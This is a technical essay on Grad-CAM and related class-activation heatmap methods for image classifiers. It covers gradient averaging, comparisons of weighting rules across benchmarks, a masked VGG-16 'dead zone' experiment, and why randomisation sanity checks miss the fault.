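In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found Grad-CAM heatmaps that look like a failure of gradient averaging. They trained networks to sort wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on a silicon wafer, into eight defect patterns and a defect-free class. One network was a ResNet18 with added attention modules, which multiply the feature maps by learned factors, first by one factor per channel and then by one per position. Its average accuracy across the nine classes was 90%.

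For one wafer with a cluster of faulty chips in the centre, Grad-CAM's heatmap was almost entirely dark. More often, the heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner, whatever the class. Jia and colleagues then set pixels to zero, starting with the hottest, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A smaller area is better because the probability fell sooner. Grad-CAM scored 0.486, hardly better than the 0.498 for a random order.

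The heatmaps were computed at the output of the last attention module, which the classifier receives directly. The network's 11,219,793 parameters match a standard ResNet18 with four attention modules and a final layer that has 512 inputs, one for each pooled feature map. A dense head on a 2 × 2 grid would need 2,048 inputs and 13,824 more weights. So the head is almost certainly pooled and linear, in which case averaging can't have caused the bad heatmaps, because the element-wise map would have been blank or misplaced in the same way.

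Jia and colleagues confirmed that the gradients were not zero and attributed the problem to "the gradient signal at these layers". But with this head, the gradients for a class are its fixed weights divided by the number of positions, so they are the same for every wafer. Any difference between two heatmaps for the same class must come from the activations.

The size of the grid is a more likely cause. ResNet18 normally shrinks an image by a factor of 32, which leaves a 64 × 64 wafer map with only 2 × 2 positions, too few to trace a defect. After bilinear interpolation, the centre of the heatmap is the average of all four values, so it can never be hotter than the hottest corner, even if the defect is in the centre. Rescaling also stretches small differences between the four values to the full colour range. The receptive field adds to the problem, because the attention modules compute their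 channel factors from entire feature maps, which makes each of the four positions depend on the whole wafer.

The attention module may explain the blob's fixed location. It multiplies all channels at a position by the same factor, so a consistently high factor in the upper left could produce the blob. In that case, the heatmap would correctly show a large contribution from that position. This is only a hypothesis, but comparing the factors across wafers could test it.

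A blank heatmap can be correct too. If the ReLU sets all four values to zero, no position contributed positively and the class score is no higher than its bias. The network can still predict that class if the other scores are lower. For example, it could classify a wafer as defect-free because it finds no evidence of any defect.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues used RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. With 4,000 masks per wafer, it scored 0.091 on the same network, so the network did rely on pixels that a heatmap could identify. However, RISE had an advantage because it replaces pixels with zeros, as the test does. The test's results also depend on how pixels are replaced. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 moved from third to first among their four combinations of network and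 heatmap method, with a score of 0.559.

They also trained the same type of network to find defects in photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, for which the grid would be 8 × 8. Grad-CAM scored 0.413 there and RISE only 0.886. This fits the explanation that the 2 × 2 grid was too coarse, but the second network was also pretrained on ImageNet and had only two classes.

The same study reports misplaced heatmaps for DenseNet121, and averaging may have caused these. Jia and colleagues computed the heatmaps from the output of the network's last dense block. In the usual PyTorch version, a normalisation step and a ReLU lie between that block and the pooling. The gradient in each channel is then zero where the ReLU is off and a constant where it is on, so Grad-CAM and the element-wise map can differ. Computing both would show whether averaging shifted the highlighted regions.

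## Other ways to weight the feature maps

Researchers have proposed many replacements for Grad-CAM's mean gradient. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such heatmap methods and groups them mainly by mechanism, such as gradients or repeated forward passes. The important distinction for the averaging problem is whether a method gives each feature map a single weight or a separate weight at each position.

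Every method with one weight per feature map computes

$$L_p = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big),$$

where $h$ is a ReLU or leaves the sum unchanged. The earlier proof that positions with equal activations get equal heat applies to all of these methods, whatever rule supplies $\alpha_k$. A better rule can change only which features the heatmap emphasises.

### One weight per channel

Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and takes a weighted sum of the positive ones, with the aim of covering objects more completely. The exact rule contains second and third derivatives of the output. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, explains that the method replaces these with squares and cubes of the gradient, which is valid only if the class score passes through an exponential function. If $S_k$ is the sum of the activations in feature map $k$, the rule then simplifies to

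$$\alpha_k = \sum_{p:\, g^k_p > 0} \frac{g^k_p}{2 + g^k_p S_k}.$$

When $g^k_p S_k$ is much larger than 2, each term is close to $1/S_k$, so the weight depends mostly on how many positions have a positive gradient and hardly at all on how large those gradients are.

XGrad-CAM averages the gradients too, but it counts each one in proportion to the activation at its position:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_p g^k_p A^k_p}{\sum_p A^k_p}.$$

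XGrad-CAM computes each feature map's weight by averaging its gradients in proportion to the activations, so a gradient at a position where the feature is absent has no effect. Multiplying this weight by the sum of the activations gives $\sum_p g^k_p A^k_p$, so each feature map contributes the same total as in the element-wise map. With a single dense layer, the XGrad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to the class score minus the bias. This weighting restores the covariance term that Grad-CAM drops. However, XGrad-CAM spreads each feature's total over the grid in proportion to the activations, even if all of it came from one position.

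Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. It sets one feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network again, and uses the drop in the class score, divided by the original score, as that map's weight. If the original score is positive, this division doesn't change the heatmap after rescaling.

Score-CAM doesn't use gradients either. It enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so only the areas where the feature is active remain visible. The network then scores the masked image. Score-CAM repeats this for every feature map and applies a softmax to the scores to get the weights. The weights are all positive, and the softmax exaggerates differences between the scores. If one masked image scores 5 points higher than another, its feature map gets about 150 times the weight.

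The earlier example had one feature map with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 0, followed by a dense layer. The table shows the channel weight under each rule for the same four sets of dense-layer weights. It leaves out Score-CAM because a softmax over a single feature map always gives 1.

| Dense-layer weights | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM | Ablation-CAM (drop in score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 8 |
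| 2, −1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 2, −3, 0, 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.44 | −4 |
| 2, 0, 0, −10 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 8 |

XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM correct the heatmap in the last row, which was blank under Grad-CAM because of a weight at a position where the feature is absent. Grad-CAM++ produces the same heatmap in all four rows, including the third, where position 2 contributes −12.

In the first row, all the rules give position 2 as much heat as position 1, although position 2 contributes nothing. Ablation-CAM measures the feature map's effect correctly there, since removing the map lowers the score from 8 to 0. The error therefore comes from multiplying the whole map by a single weight, not from the use of gradients.

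With hundreds of feature maps, well-chosen channel weights could often reproduce the correct contributions. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps and 196 positions, so there are more weights to choose than values to match. But none of these methods chooses its weights to match the contributions. The weights would also have to be huge if two positions had nearly the same activations but very different contributions.

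Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are also slow because they need a forward pass for every feature map. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) reports that on VGG-16, Score-CAM took about 44 times as long as Grad-CAM, and Ablation-CAM took about 50 times as long. Cai reports that Score-CAM would need more than 32 hours for 50,000 images on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

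### One weight per position

HiResCAM, the element-wise map, keeps each gradient at its own position and is exact for a single dense layer. LayerCAM does the same but first sets negative gradients to zero:

$$L_p = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_p)\, A^k_p.$$

Suppose one feature adds 8 to the score at some position and another subtracts 12 there. HiResCAM gives the position −4, which the final ReLU turns into zero. LayerCAM gives it 8, so the viewer can tell that something there supports the class. Because positive and negative terms don't cancel in LayerCAM, its heatmaps tend to be fuller. Eshghi and colleagues note that LayerCAM can also collect fine detail from earlier layers, where the grids have more positions.

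But the values no longer add up to the score. With a single dense layer and non-negative activations, their total is

$$\sum_p L_p = (y - b) + \sum_p \sum_k \big|\min(g^k_p, 0)\big|\, A^k_p.$$

The last term is the total size of the negative evidence that LayerCAM leaves out. If the position above is the only active one and there is no bias, the score is −4 and the LayerCAM total is 8. The heatmap highlights the position even though removing it would raise the score.

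This matters most when the user asks about a class with little evidence in the image. Nearly every class gets some positive terms from the features of a prominent object, even if the negative terms outweigh them. Cai tested this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. He asked for a heatmap for "yellow lady's slipper", the class that ResNet-18 ranked least likely, and argues that a good explanation should not focus on the animals here. He criticises LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ for tending to highlight the foreground, which he considers localisation rather than explanation.

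LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ can also make the heatmap worse for a network with a pooled head, where Grad-CAM was already exact. If $w_k$ is the classifier weight and $\bar{A}^k$ the mean activation, Grad-CAM++ replaces $w_k$ with

$$\frac{w_k}{2 + w_k \bar{A}^k}$$

when $w_k$ is positive, and with zero otherwise. It therefore removes the evidence against the class and shrinks the strongest evidence for it. LayerCAM keeps the positive weights as they are but also removes the negative ones.

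### Newer proposals

Most recent methods improve something other than the single weight. Expected Grad-CAM, by Buono and colleagues, addresses saturation, where the score has stopped responding to a feature that raised it. In the earlier example, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$, the score is 1 at an activation of 2, but the gradient is zero. As the activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 until the activation reaches 1 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is how much the score rose.

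Expected Grad-CAM applies this idea to whole images. It draws reference images from a dataset, computes gradients at random points between each reference and the image to be explained, and averages them with some smoothing. Integrated Grad-CAM, an older method, uses one fixed reference instead. Like Grad-CAM, Expected Grad-CAM then averages the result over all positions of each feature map, so each map still gets a single weight. In timings on VGG-16, Expected Grad-CAM took about 19 times as long as Grad-CAM.

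Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, treats the positions as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. A position's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the positions could join. If a linear approximation at the current activations replaces the network, this value is the sum of gradient times activation, which is the element-wise map. ShapleyCAM adds a correction for curvature. If $A$ is the list of all activations and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, it replaces the gradients $g$ with

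$$g - \tfrac{1}{2} H A.$$

ShapleyCAM then averages these corrected gradients over each feature map, so each map still has a single weight. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps the corrected gradient at each position without averaging.

The correction can do little for a head made of dense layers and ReLUs, because such a head is piecewise linear and the second derivatives of the class score are zero wherever they exist. In the earlier example $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 5)$ with two activations of 4, each position has a Shapley value of 1.5, because it adds 3 to the score if it is added second and nothing if it is added first. The element-wise map gives each position 4, and ShapleyCAM-H would too, because the second derivatives are zero here.

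Cai's correction is not exactly zero in practice because he explains a different quantity, the class score plus the logarithm of the class's probability. With this target, the heatmap for class $c$ before the ReLU becomes

$$E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k),$$

where $k$ runs over the other classes, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E_k$ is its heatmap. A patch of fur that adds 8 to both "dog" and "cat" cancels out of the difference between those two classes. The plain class score remains in the target because the difference terms vanish when the network is almost certain. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and a heatmap based on the probability alone failed to highlight the animal.

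Among the newer methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, Finer-CAM has a similar aim. It explains why the score for one class is higher than the score for a similar class. This is useful for telling apart two species of bird, but each feature map still gets a single weight. If Grad-CAM's rule supplies the weights, each one is the difference between two mean gradients. DiffCAM compares distributions of features instead of explaining a class score.

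### Insertion and deletion tests

An insertion test reverses the deletion test that Jia and colleagues used on wafer maps. It starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels from hottest to coldest, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

Buono and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have dense heads, and ResNet-50, which has a pooled head. Each cell below gives the insertion result, then the deletion result. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages over several noisy copies of the image.

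| Method | One weight per | VGG-16 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | channel | 0.60 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | channel | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.18 | 0.84 / 0.21 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | channel | 0.44 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.30 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | channel | 0.61 / 0.09 | 0.51 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.21 |
| XGrad-CAM | channel | 0.62 / 0.09 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.21 |
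| Score-CAM | channel | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.15 | 0.83 / 0.23 |
| Ablation-CAM | channel | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.85 / 0.21 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | channel | 0.65 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.21 |
| HiResCAM | position | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.21 |
| LayerCAM | position | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.22 |

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM tie on ResNet-50. This is expected with a pooled head, because all three rules give the same weights when the gradient is constant within each feature map.

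On the networks with dense heads, weighting each position separately did not improve the results. HiResCAM's insertion score was 0.03 lower than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16 and 0.01 lower on AlexNet, and its deletion scores were slightly worse. Expected Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, which both keep one weight per channel, had the best results on VGG-16. Expected Grad-CAM's lead needs independent confirmation because its own authors ran the tests and gave no margins of error.

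These results count against the idea that position-wise weights always rank image regions better. They are weaker evidence about contributions, because HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover networks with three dense layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet. The gradients describe how the network responds to small changes to the original image. Removing a large part of the image switches many ReLUs on or off, and the original gradients may then no longer apply. Gradients averaged over the feature map might predict the response to such large changes better, even if they describe less accurately how the network processed the original image.

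The shape of the hot region may also affect the insertion test. A network can recognise a dog more easily from one connected patch than from the same number of pixels in scattered pieces. A smoother heatmap would therefore have an advantage, whether or not it divides the score correctly.

Infidelity, another measure in the same study, favours HiResCAM. It compares the change in output predicted from a heatmap with the actual change after a random perturbation, so the size of the heatmap's values matters as well as their order. On VGG-16, HiResCAM scored 5.73 and Grad-CAM scored 8.12, where lower is better. But the measure seems unreliable, because in another run, on 500 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the two methods scored 77.6 and 94.2 on ResNet-50, where their heatmaps should have been identical.

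### Fading parts of the image

Cai compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. He multiplied each image by its heatmap, which fades the cold regions, and recorded the average percentage loss in the predicted class's probability, counting any gain as zero, and how often the probability rose. He then faded the hot regions instead, where a larger loss is better. The table shows the results for VGG-16, on which LayerCAM is identical to Grad-CAM Element-wise, another variant he tested. In the last row, each feature map has a random weight between −1 and 1.

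| Method | Loss with cold regions faded (%) | Images with a rise (%) | Loss with hot regions faded (%) | Average heat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 20.4 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 31.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.4 | 26.7 | 38.0 | 31.9 |
| LayerCAM | 22.5 | 27.2 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 30.0 | 38.7 | 30.1 |
| HiResCAM | 25.1 | 27.7 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Random weights | 72.4 | 4.6 | 15.1 | 16.8 |

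Grad-CAM again did better than HiResCAM, but part of the gap may come from the amount of heat in their heatmaps. A heatmap with more heat has an advantage in both tests, because it leaves more of the image visible when the cold regions fade and removes more of it when the hot regions fade. HiResCAM's heatmaps had the least heat apart from the random ones. Cai warns that a useless heatmap covering almost the whole image would get nearly perfect results on the first two measures. On a combined measure that penalises heat, HiResCAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, with 78.4 against 78.1.

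XGrad-CAM had the best results on all three probability measures and also beat Grad-CAM in the insertion tests on both dense-head networks. Its advantage over Grad-CAM is that it gets each feature map's total right. For these networks and tests, that seems to help more than placing the total at the right positions.

ShapleyCAM made almost no difference. On VGG-16, its loss with the cold regions faded was 22.68%, compared with 22.67% for Grad-CAM.

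### Comparisons on pooled networks

Cai also tested seven convolutional networks with pooled heads, taking the heatmaps from the layer just before the pooling. On all seven, fading the cold regions caused a smaller loss of probability with Grad-CAM than with Grad-CAM++, and raised the probability for more images. On ResNet-50, the loss was 13.8% with Grad-CAM and 14.3% with Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also contained less heat in six of the networks.

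Averaging the gradients has no effect at this layer, so these wins are not evidence that averaging is harmless. Grad-CAM++ probably did worse because it discards negative evidence and shrinks strong positive evidence.

Cai also took the heatmaps from the last convolution instead. A normalisation step and a ReLU lie between that layer and the pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could differ. Grad-CAM's loss was 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points smaller than HiResCAM's on the four ResNets, but 1.1 points larger on MobileNetV2. The choice of layer made a bigger difference. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's loss was 16.9% at the last convolution and 13.8% directly before the pooling.

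XGrad-CAM did badly at the last convolution, with a loss of 40.0% on ResNet-50, likely because activations there can be negative. Their sum can then be close to zero, and dividing by it can make the channel weight very large or give it the wrong sign.

Some recent networks combine two kinds of pooling. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. Its head passes both the mean and the maximum of each feature map through dense layers. They used deletion and insertion tests to check the network's Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps. The plant-disease network in *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) also has a dual-pooling head.

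With such a head, averaging can change the heatmap. Suppose a feature map has activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the score is twice the mean plus the maximum, or 5 + 5 = 10. The gradient is 1.5 at position 1, which has the maximum, and 0.5 everywhere else. The element-wise map is 7.5, 2, 0.5 and 0, while Grad-CAM gives 3.75, 3, 0.75 and 0. Position 2 contributes 20% of the score but gets 40% of the heat in Grad-CAM's map. Comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ can't reveal this error because both use one weight per channel. A test of averaging would have to include HiResCAM or another position-wise method.

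### Noise in position-wise weights

The main argument for using a single weight per feature map is that averaging reduces noise in the gradients. If the errors in VGG-16's 196 gradients per feature map were independent, averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of 14, but the shared dense-layer units described earlier make the errors positively correlated, so the reduction is smaller. HiResCAM also reduces some of the noise by summing over 512 feature maps. Cai similarly defends Grad-CAM by arguing that gradients may be inaccurate but feature maps reliably preserve the image's layout, so a single weight retains more of that layout.

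Max pooling adds to the unevenness. In the standard VGG-16, the last convolution and its ReLU are followed by a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest activation in each block of 2 × 2 positions. Cai computed his heatmaps before this layer, so at least three of every four gradients in each feature map were zero. These zeros correctly reflect which activations the head received, but they can make a HiResCAM heatmap look speckled. Computing the heatmap after max pooling avoids this but gives a coarser 7 × 7 grid.

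Using earlier layers to get more detail carries a similar risk. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if they don't target the class well.

The measurements so far do not show that HiResCAM is less stable than Grad-CAM. Cai recomputed each heatmap after fading the image regions with low heatmap values, then measured how well the two versions correlated. On VGG-16, HiResCAM scored 90.4 and Grad-CAM 89.6, where 100 means perfect correlation.

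Buono and colleagues report a much worse result for HiResCAM, whose average sensitivity to small changes in the image was 1.00 on VGG-16, compared with 0.20 for Grad-CAM. But Ablation-CAM, which uses no gradients, also scored 1.00. In a related test, they excluded both methods because tiny changes to the image produced heatmaps of zeros. They also excluded HiResCAM on ResNet-50 but kept Grad-CAM, although the two methods should give the same heatmap on that network. A software fault is therefore a more likely explanation for HiResCAM's score than noisy gradients.

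## A network that cannot see part of the image

Nobody knows in advance which regions of an image an ordinary network uses, so insertion and deletion tests cannot establish whether Grad-CAM highlights unused ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore built a network that provably ignores part of the image. They cut the connections between the lower part of the image and the class scores, then trained the network on ImageNet. Grad-CAM's heatmaps still highlighted the lower part.

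### Cutting the connections

The network is a modified VGG-16. Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max-pooling layer, so the first dense layer receives a full 14 × 14 grid from each of the 256 feature maps in their version. In that dense layer, they set the weights for the lower nine rows to zero and kept them at zero throughout training. The class scores therefore depend only on the activations in the top five rows.

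The network can still use more than the top 5/14 of the image, because each activation draws on pixels outside its own patch. If we trace the five rows back to the input, each 3 × 3 convolution adds one row at the lower edge and each max-pooling layer doubles the number of rows. The three convolutions in the last block extend the five rows to eight, and the max pooling before them doubles these to 16. The earlier blocks extend them to 19, 38, 41, 82, 84, 168 and finally 170 rows of pixels. The image has 224 rows, so the bottom 54 rows (24% of the image) cannot affect any class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this area the dead zone.

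The masked network still works as a classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images, and the correct class was among its top five for 87.0%. The same network without the mask reached 71.5% and 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually show their subject in the centre.

### Two animals of the same kind

A heatmap can highlight the dead zone only if features are active there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the dead zone. Both sets use the same 100 classes, drawn at random from ImageNet's 398 animal classes.

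The researchers made the first set, STACK-MIX, by joining the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so they made a more realistic set, STACK-GEN, with the image generator DALL·E 3. They prompted it for a photo of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

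They measured the heat in the dead zone with

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the heatmap after enlargement, $\Lambda_{\text{dead}}$ is its bottom 54 rows, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives $\mu$ multiplied by 100. The ± values are not defined in the paper but look like standard deviations across images.

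| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

These scores are not percentages of the total heat. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49 (the square root of 54/224, times 100), although only 24% of its heat would lie in the dead zone. If the heat were spread evenly within the dead zone and evenly within the rest of the image, Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 would mean that about 12% of the total lay in the dead zone. Real heatmaps are less even, so the score doesn't determine the exact share.

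Every method with one weight per feature map put heat in the dead zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so their results confirm on a trained network that the single weight is enough to cause the error. Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that give the highest class score when the heatmap masks the image, did worse than Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern shared by the feature maps and ignores the class score, so the mask in the dense layer has no effect on its formula.

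In Grad-CAM, the gradients in the lower nine rows are all zero, so each channel weight is 5/14 of the mean gradient in the top five rows. This factor is the same for every feature map and disappears when the software rescales the heatmap. The final heatmap is therefore the same as if Grad-CAM had averaged the gradients over only the top five rows, then used those averages to weight the feature maps across the whole grid.

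Suppose someone replaces the dog in the dead zone with grass. The class scores and gradients stay exactly the same, but the heatmap changes because the activations in the lower rows are different.

### The zero for HiResCAM

HiResCAM's score of zero follows from its formula, because the mask makes the gradients in the lower nine rows zero. Any network with this mask would give the same result, so it provides little evidence of how accurate HiResCAM is in the rows that the network uses.

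The blank area in HiResCAM's heatmaps begins at pixel row 89 and covers 61% of the image. This is too large, because rows 89 to 170 can still affect the class scores. The heatmaps correctly show which positions in the feature maps the network used, but not which pixels can affect the scores.

*FAME* (2026), which introduces a method for tracing feature-map activations back to pixels, found a similar mismatch in face-recognition networks. In IResNet34, a relatively shallow network, each position in the feature map corresponded to a fixed local area of the face. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, positions at the top of the feature map depended on the centre of the face. A heatmap could therefore highlight an area near the forehead because of features around the nose.

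Because of the same mismatch, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' measure probably understates Grad-CAM's error in the feature maps. Nine of the 14 rows contribute nothing to the score, but the dead zone covers only about the lowest three and a half of those nine. The measure doesn't count heat in the rest as an error, because the pixels underneath can still affect the score.

### Heat from random weights

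Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that a masked network can be expected to produce this kind of heat before training. Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and a single dense layer without biases. The dense layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. All other weights, including those in the filters, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

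Let the feature maps have $h \times w$ positions before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and let $m_p$ be the patch of the image that a filter covers at position $p$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at that position satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_p] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_p\rVert_2.$$

The right-hand side is positive unless every pixel in the patch is zero. So the expected heat is positive wherever the image is not blank, including the half that the network can't use.

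The proof starts with the channel weights. Each one is the sum of a feature map's remaining dense-layer weights, divided by $hw$. Since those weights are random with mean zero, the channel weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a given set of filters, Grad-CAM's value before the ReLU is a sum of such channel weights multiplied by fixed activations. It is therefore also normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation

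$$s_p = \frac{\tau}{hw}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{2}}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_p)^2}.$$

The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the average becomes positive. If a value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, for example, its mean is 0 before the ReLU and 0.5 after it. For a normal distribution centered on zero, the mean after the ReLU is $s_p/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

The formula for $s_p$ contains the activations at position $p$ but not the dense-layer weights there. The expected heat is therefore the same whether or not the network is connected to $p$. With HiResCAM, the value at a disconnected position would be zero for every draw of the weights.

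The requirement of more than 20 filters comes from a simplification late in the proof. The activations are random too, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the sum of their squares falls below half its mean with a probability of at most $20/V$. This bound is uninformative if $V$ is 20 or less, but the exact expected value is positive for any number of filters.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image that has some activity, but they prove only that the mean heatmap value there is positive across random networks. In this setup, the value before the ReLU is negative half the time, so an active position has an even chance of being highlighted in any one random network.

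The theorem is also weak evidence about trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent of each other or of the features. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some neural networks stay close to their initial weights during training. Their own experiment with VGG-16 is better evidence, because it tests a trained network.

They also defend the restriction to one dense layer by pointing out that this has been the usual design since ResNet. But the theorem doesn't apply to ResNet, because its pooled head has no separate weights for the lower positions that could be set to zero.

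### Is the test too artificial?

A photo classifier used in practice would not have 64% of the weights in its first dense layer fixed at zero, so one could object that the experiment shows only what happens in a network built to make Grad-CAM fail.

However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not tailor the mask to Grad-CAM. They only removed connections and then trained the network in the usual way, whereas other researchers have fine-tuned networks specifically to produce misleading heatmaps. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a hot region in a Grad-CAM heatmap must have affected the score. The experiment is also evidence against the argument that errors in individual feature maps might cancel out across a trained network, because they did not cancel out in this one, which had 256 feature maps.

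It is unclear how large the error is in an ordinary dense head. No part of such a head has weights of exactly zero, and varied training photographs should make its weights for a feature more similar across positions. The test images are also unusually demanding, since each has a second animal in the area the network can't use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report the measure only for the masked network, so their scores don't show whether the heatmaps change when the network loses access to the lower animal.

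The error may be larger for images with a fixed layout, such as chest X-rays or aligned photographs of faces. In these images, the same feature can mean different things in different positions, so training may give a dense head different weights for those positions. Comparing the gradients across positions in trained networks of this kind would be a simple test of this conjecture.

One could also question the requirement that an unused region get a score of zero. Under this requirement, known as sensitivity, a feature must score zero for every input if changing it never changes the output. Grad-CAM's heat in the dead zone violates it. But in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that sensitivity is too restrictive when combined with two other common requirements. The scores must add up to the change in output from a reference input, and the explanation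 of a sum of models must be the sum of their explanations. For smooth models, the three requirements together allow little besides gradient × input plus a correction that depends on how curved the model is.

Their alternative framework drops sensitivity. One method it allows is to score a feature by holding it at its actual value and averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. An unused feature then gets the model's average output, which need not be zero but stays the same whatever the feature's value. Grad-CAM fails even this weaker standard, because its heat in the dead zone depends on the image content there.

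### Why randomisation tests miss the fault

Part of Grad-CAM's good reputation comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They were concerned that some heatmaps look convincing only because they trace an image's edges, which an edge detector can do without a trained network. They proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

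The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. One version starts at the output layer and moves down until the whole network is random, and another randomizes only one layer at a time. If the heatmap hardly changes, the method can't be explaining the trained weights.

The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

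Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Their heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Grad-CAM passed both tests, though more clearly on some measures than on others. On ImageNet, its scores on the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images, were high and close to those of the two methods that failed.

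But these tests check only whether the heatmap depends on the weights, not whether it depends on them in the right way. New random weights change the mean gradients, and therefore the Grad-CAM heatmap. This would happen with the masked VGG-16 too, even if its zeros stayed in place. Grad-CAM could therefore pass the tests even if it highlighted the part of the image that the network cannot see, both before and after the weights were randomized.

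For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3. Because this network has a pooled head, even a test designed to detect the fault would have found nothing at the layer directly before the pooling.

The first test would expose the problem in a network with a single dense layer if the tester shuffled each feature map's existing dense-layer weights among the positions instead of drawing new ones. The earlier feature map has activations of 4, 4, 1 and 0 and weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Moving the 2 to the last position lowers the class score from 8 to 0. The mean gradient is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap, with values of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0. The element-wise map changes from 8, 0, 0 and 0 to zero everywhere.

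Adebayo and colleagues point out that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that do not affect its output, and that an invariance incompatible with the task is a reason to reject the method. They tested only two kinds of change and called for others. By this reasoning, Grad-CAM's invariance to shuffled positions rules it out for anyone who needs to know which positions a dense head used.

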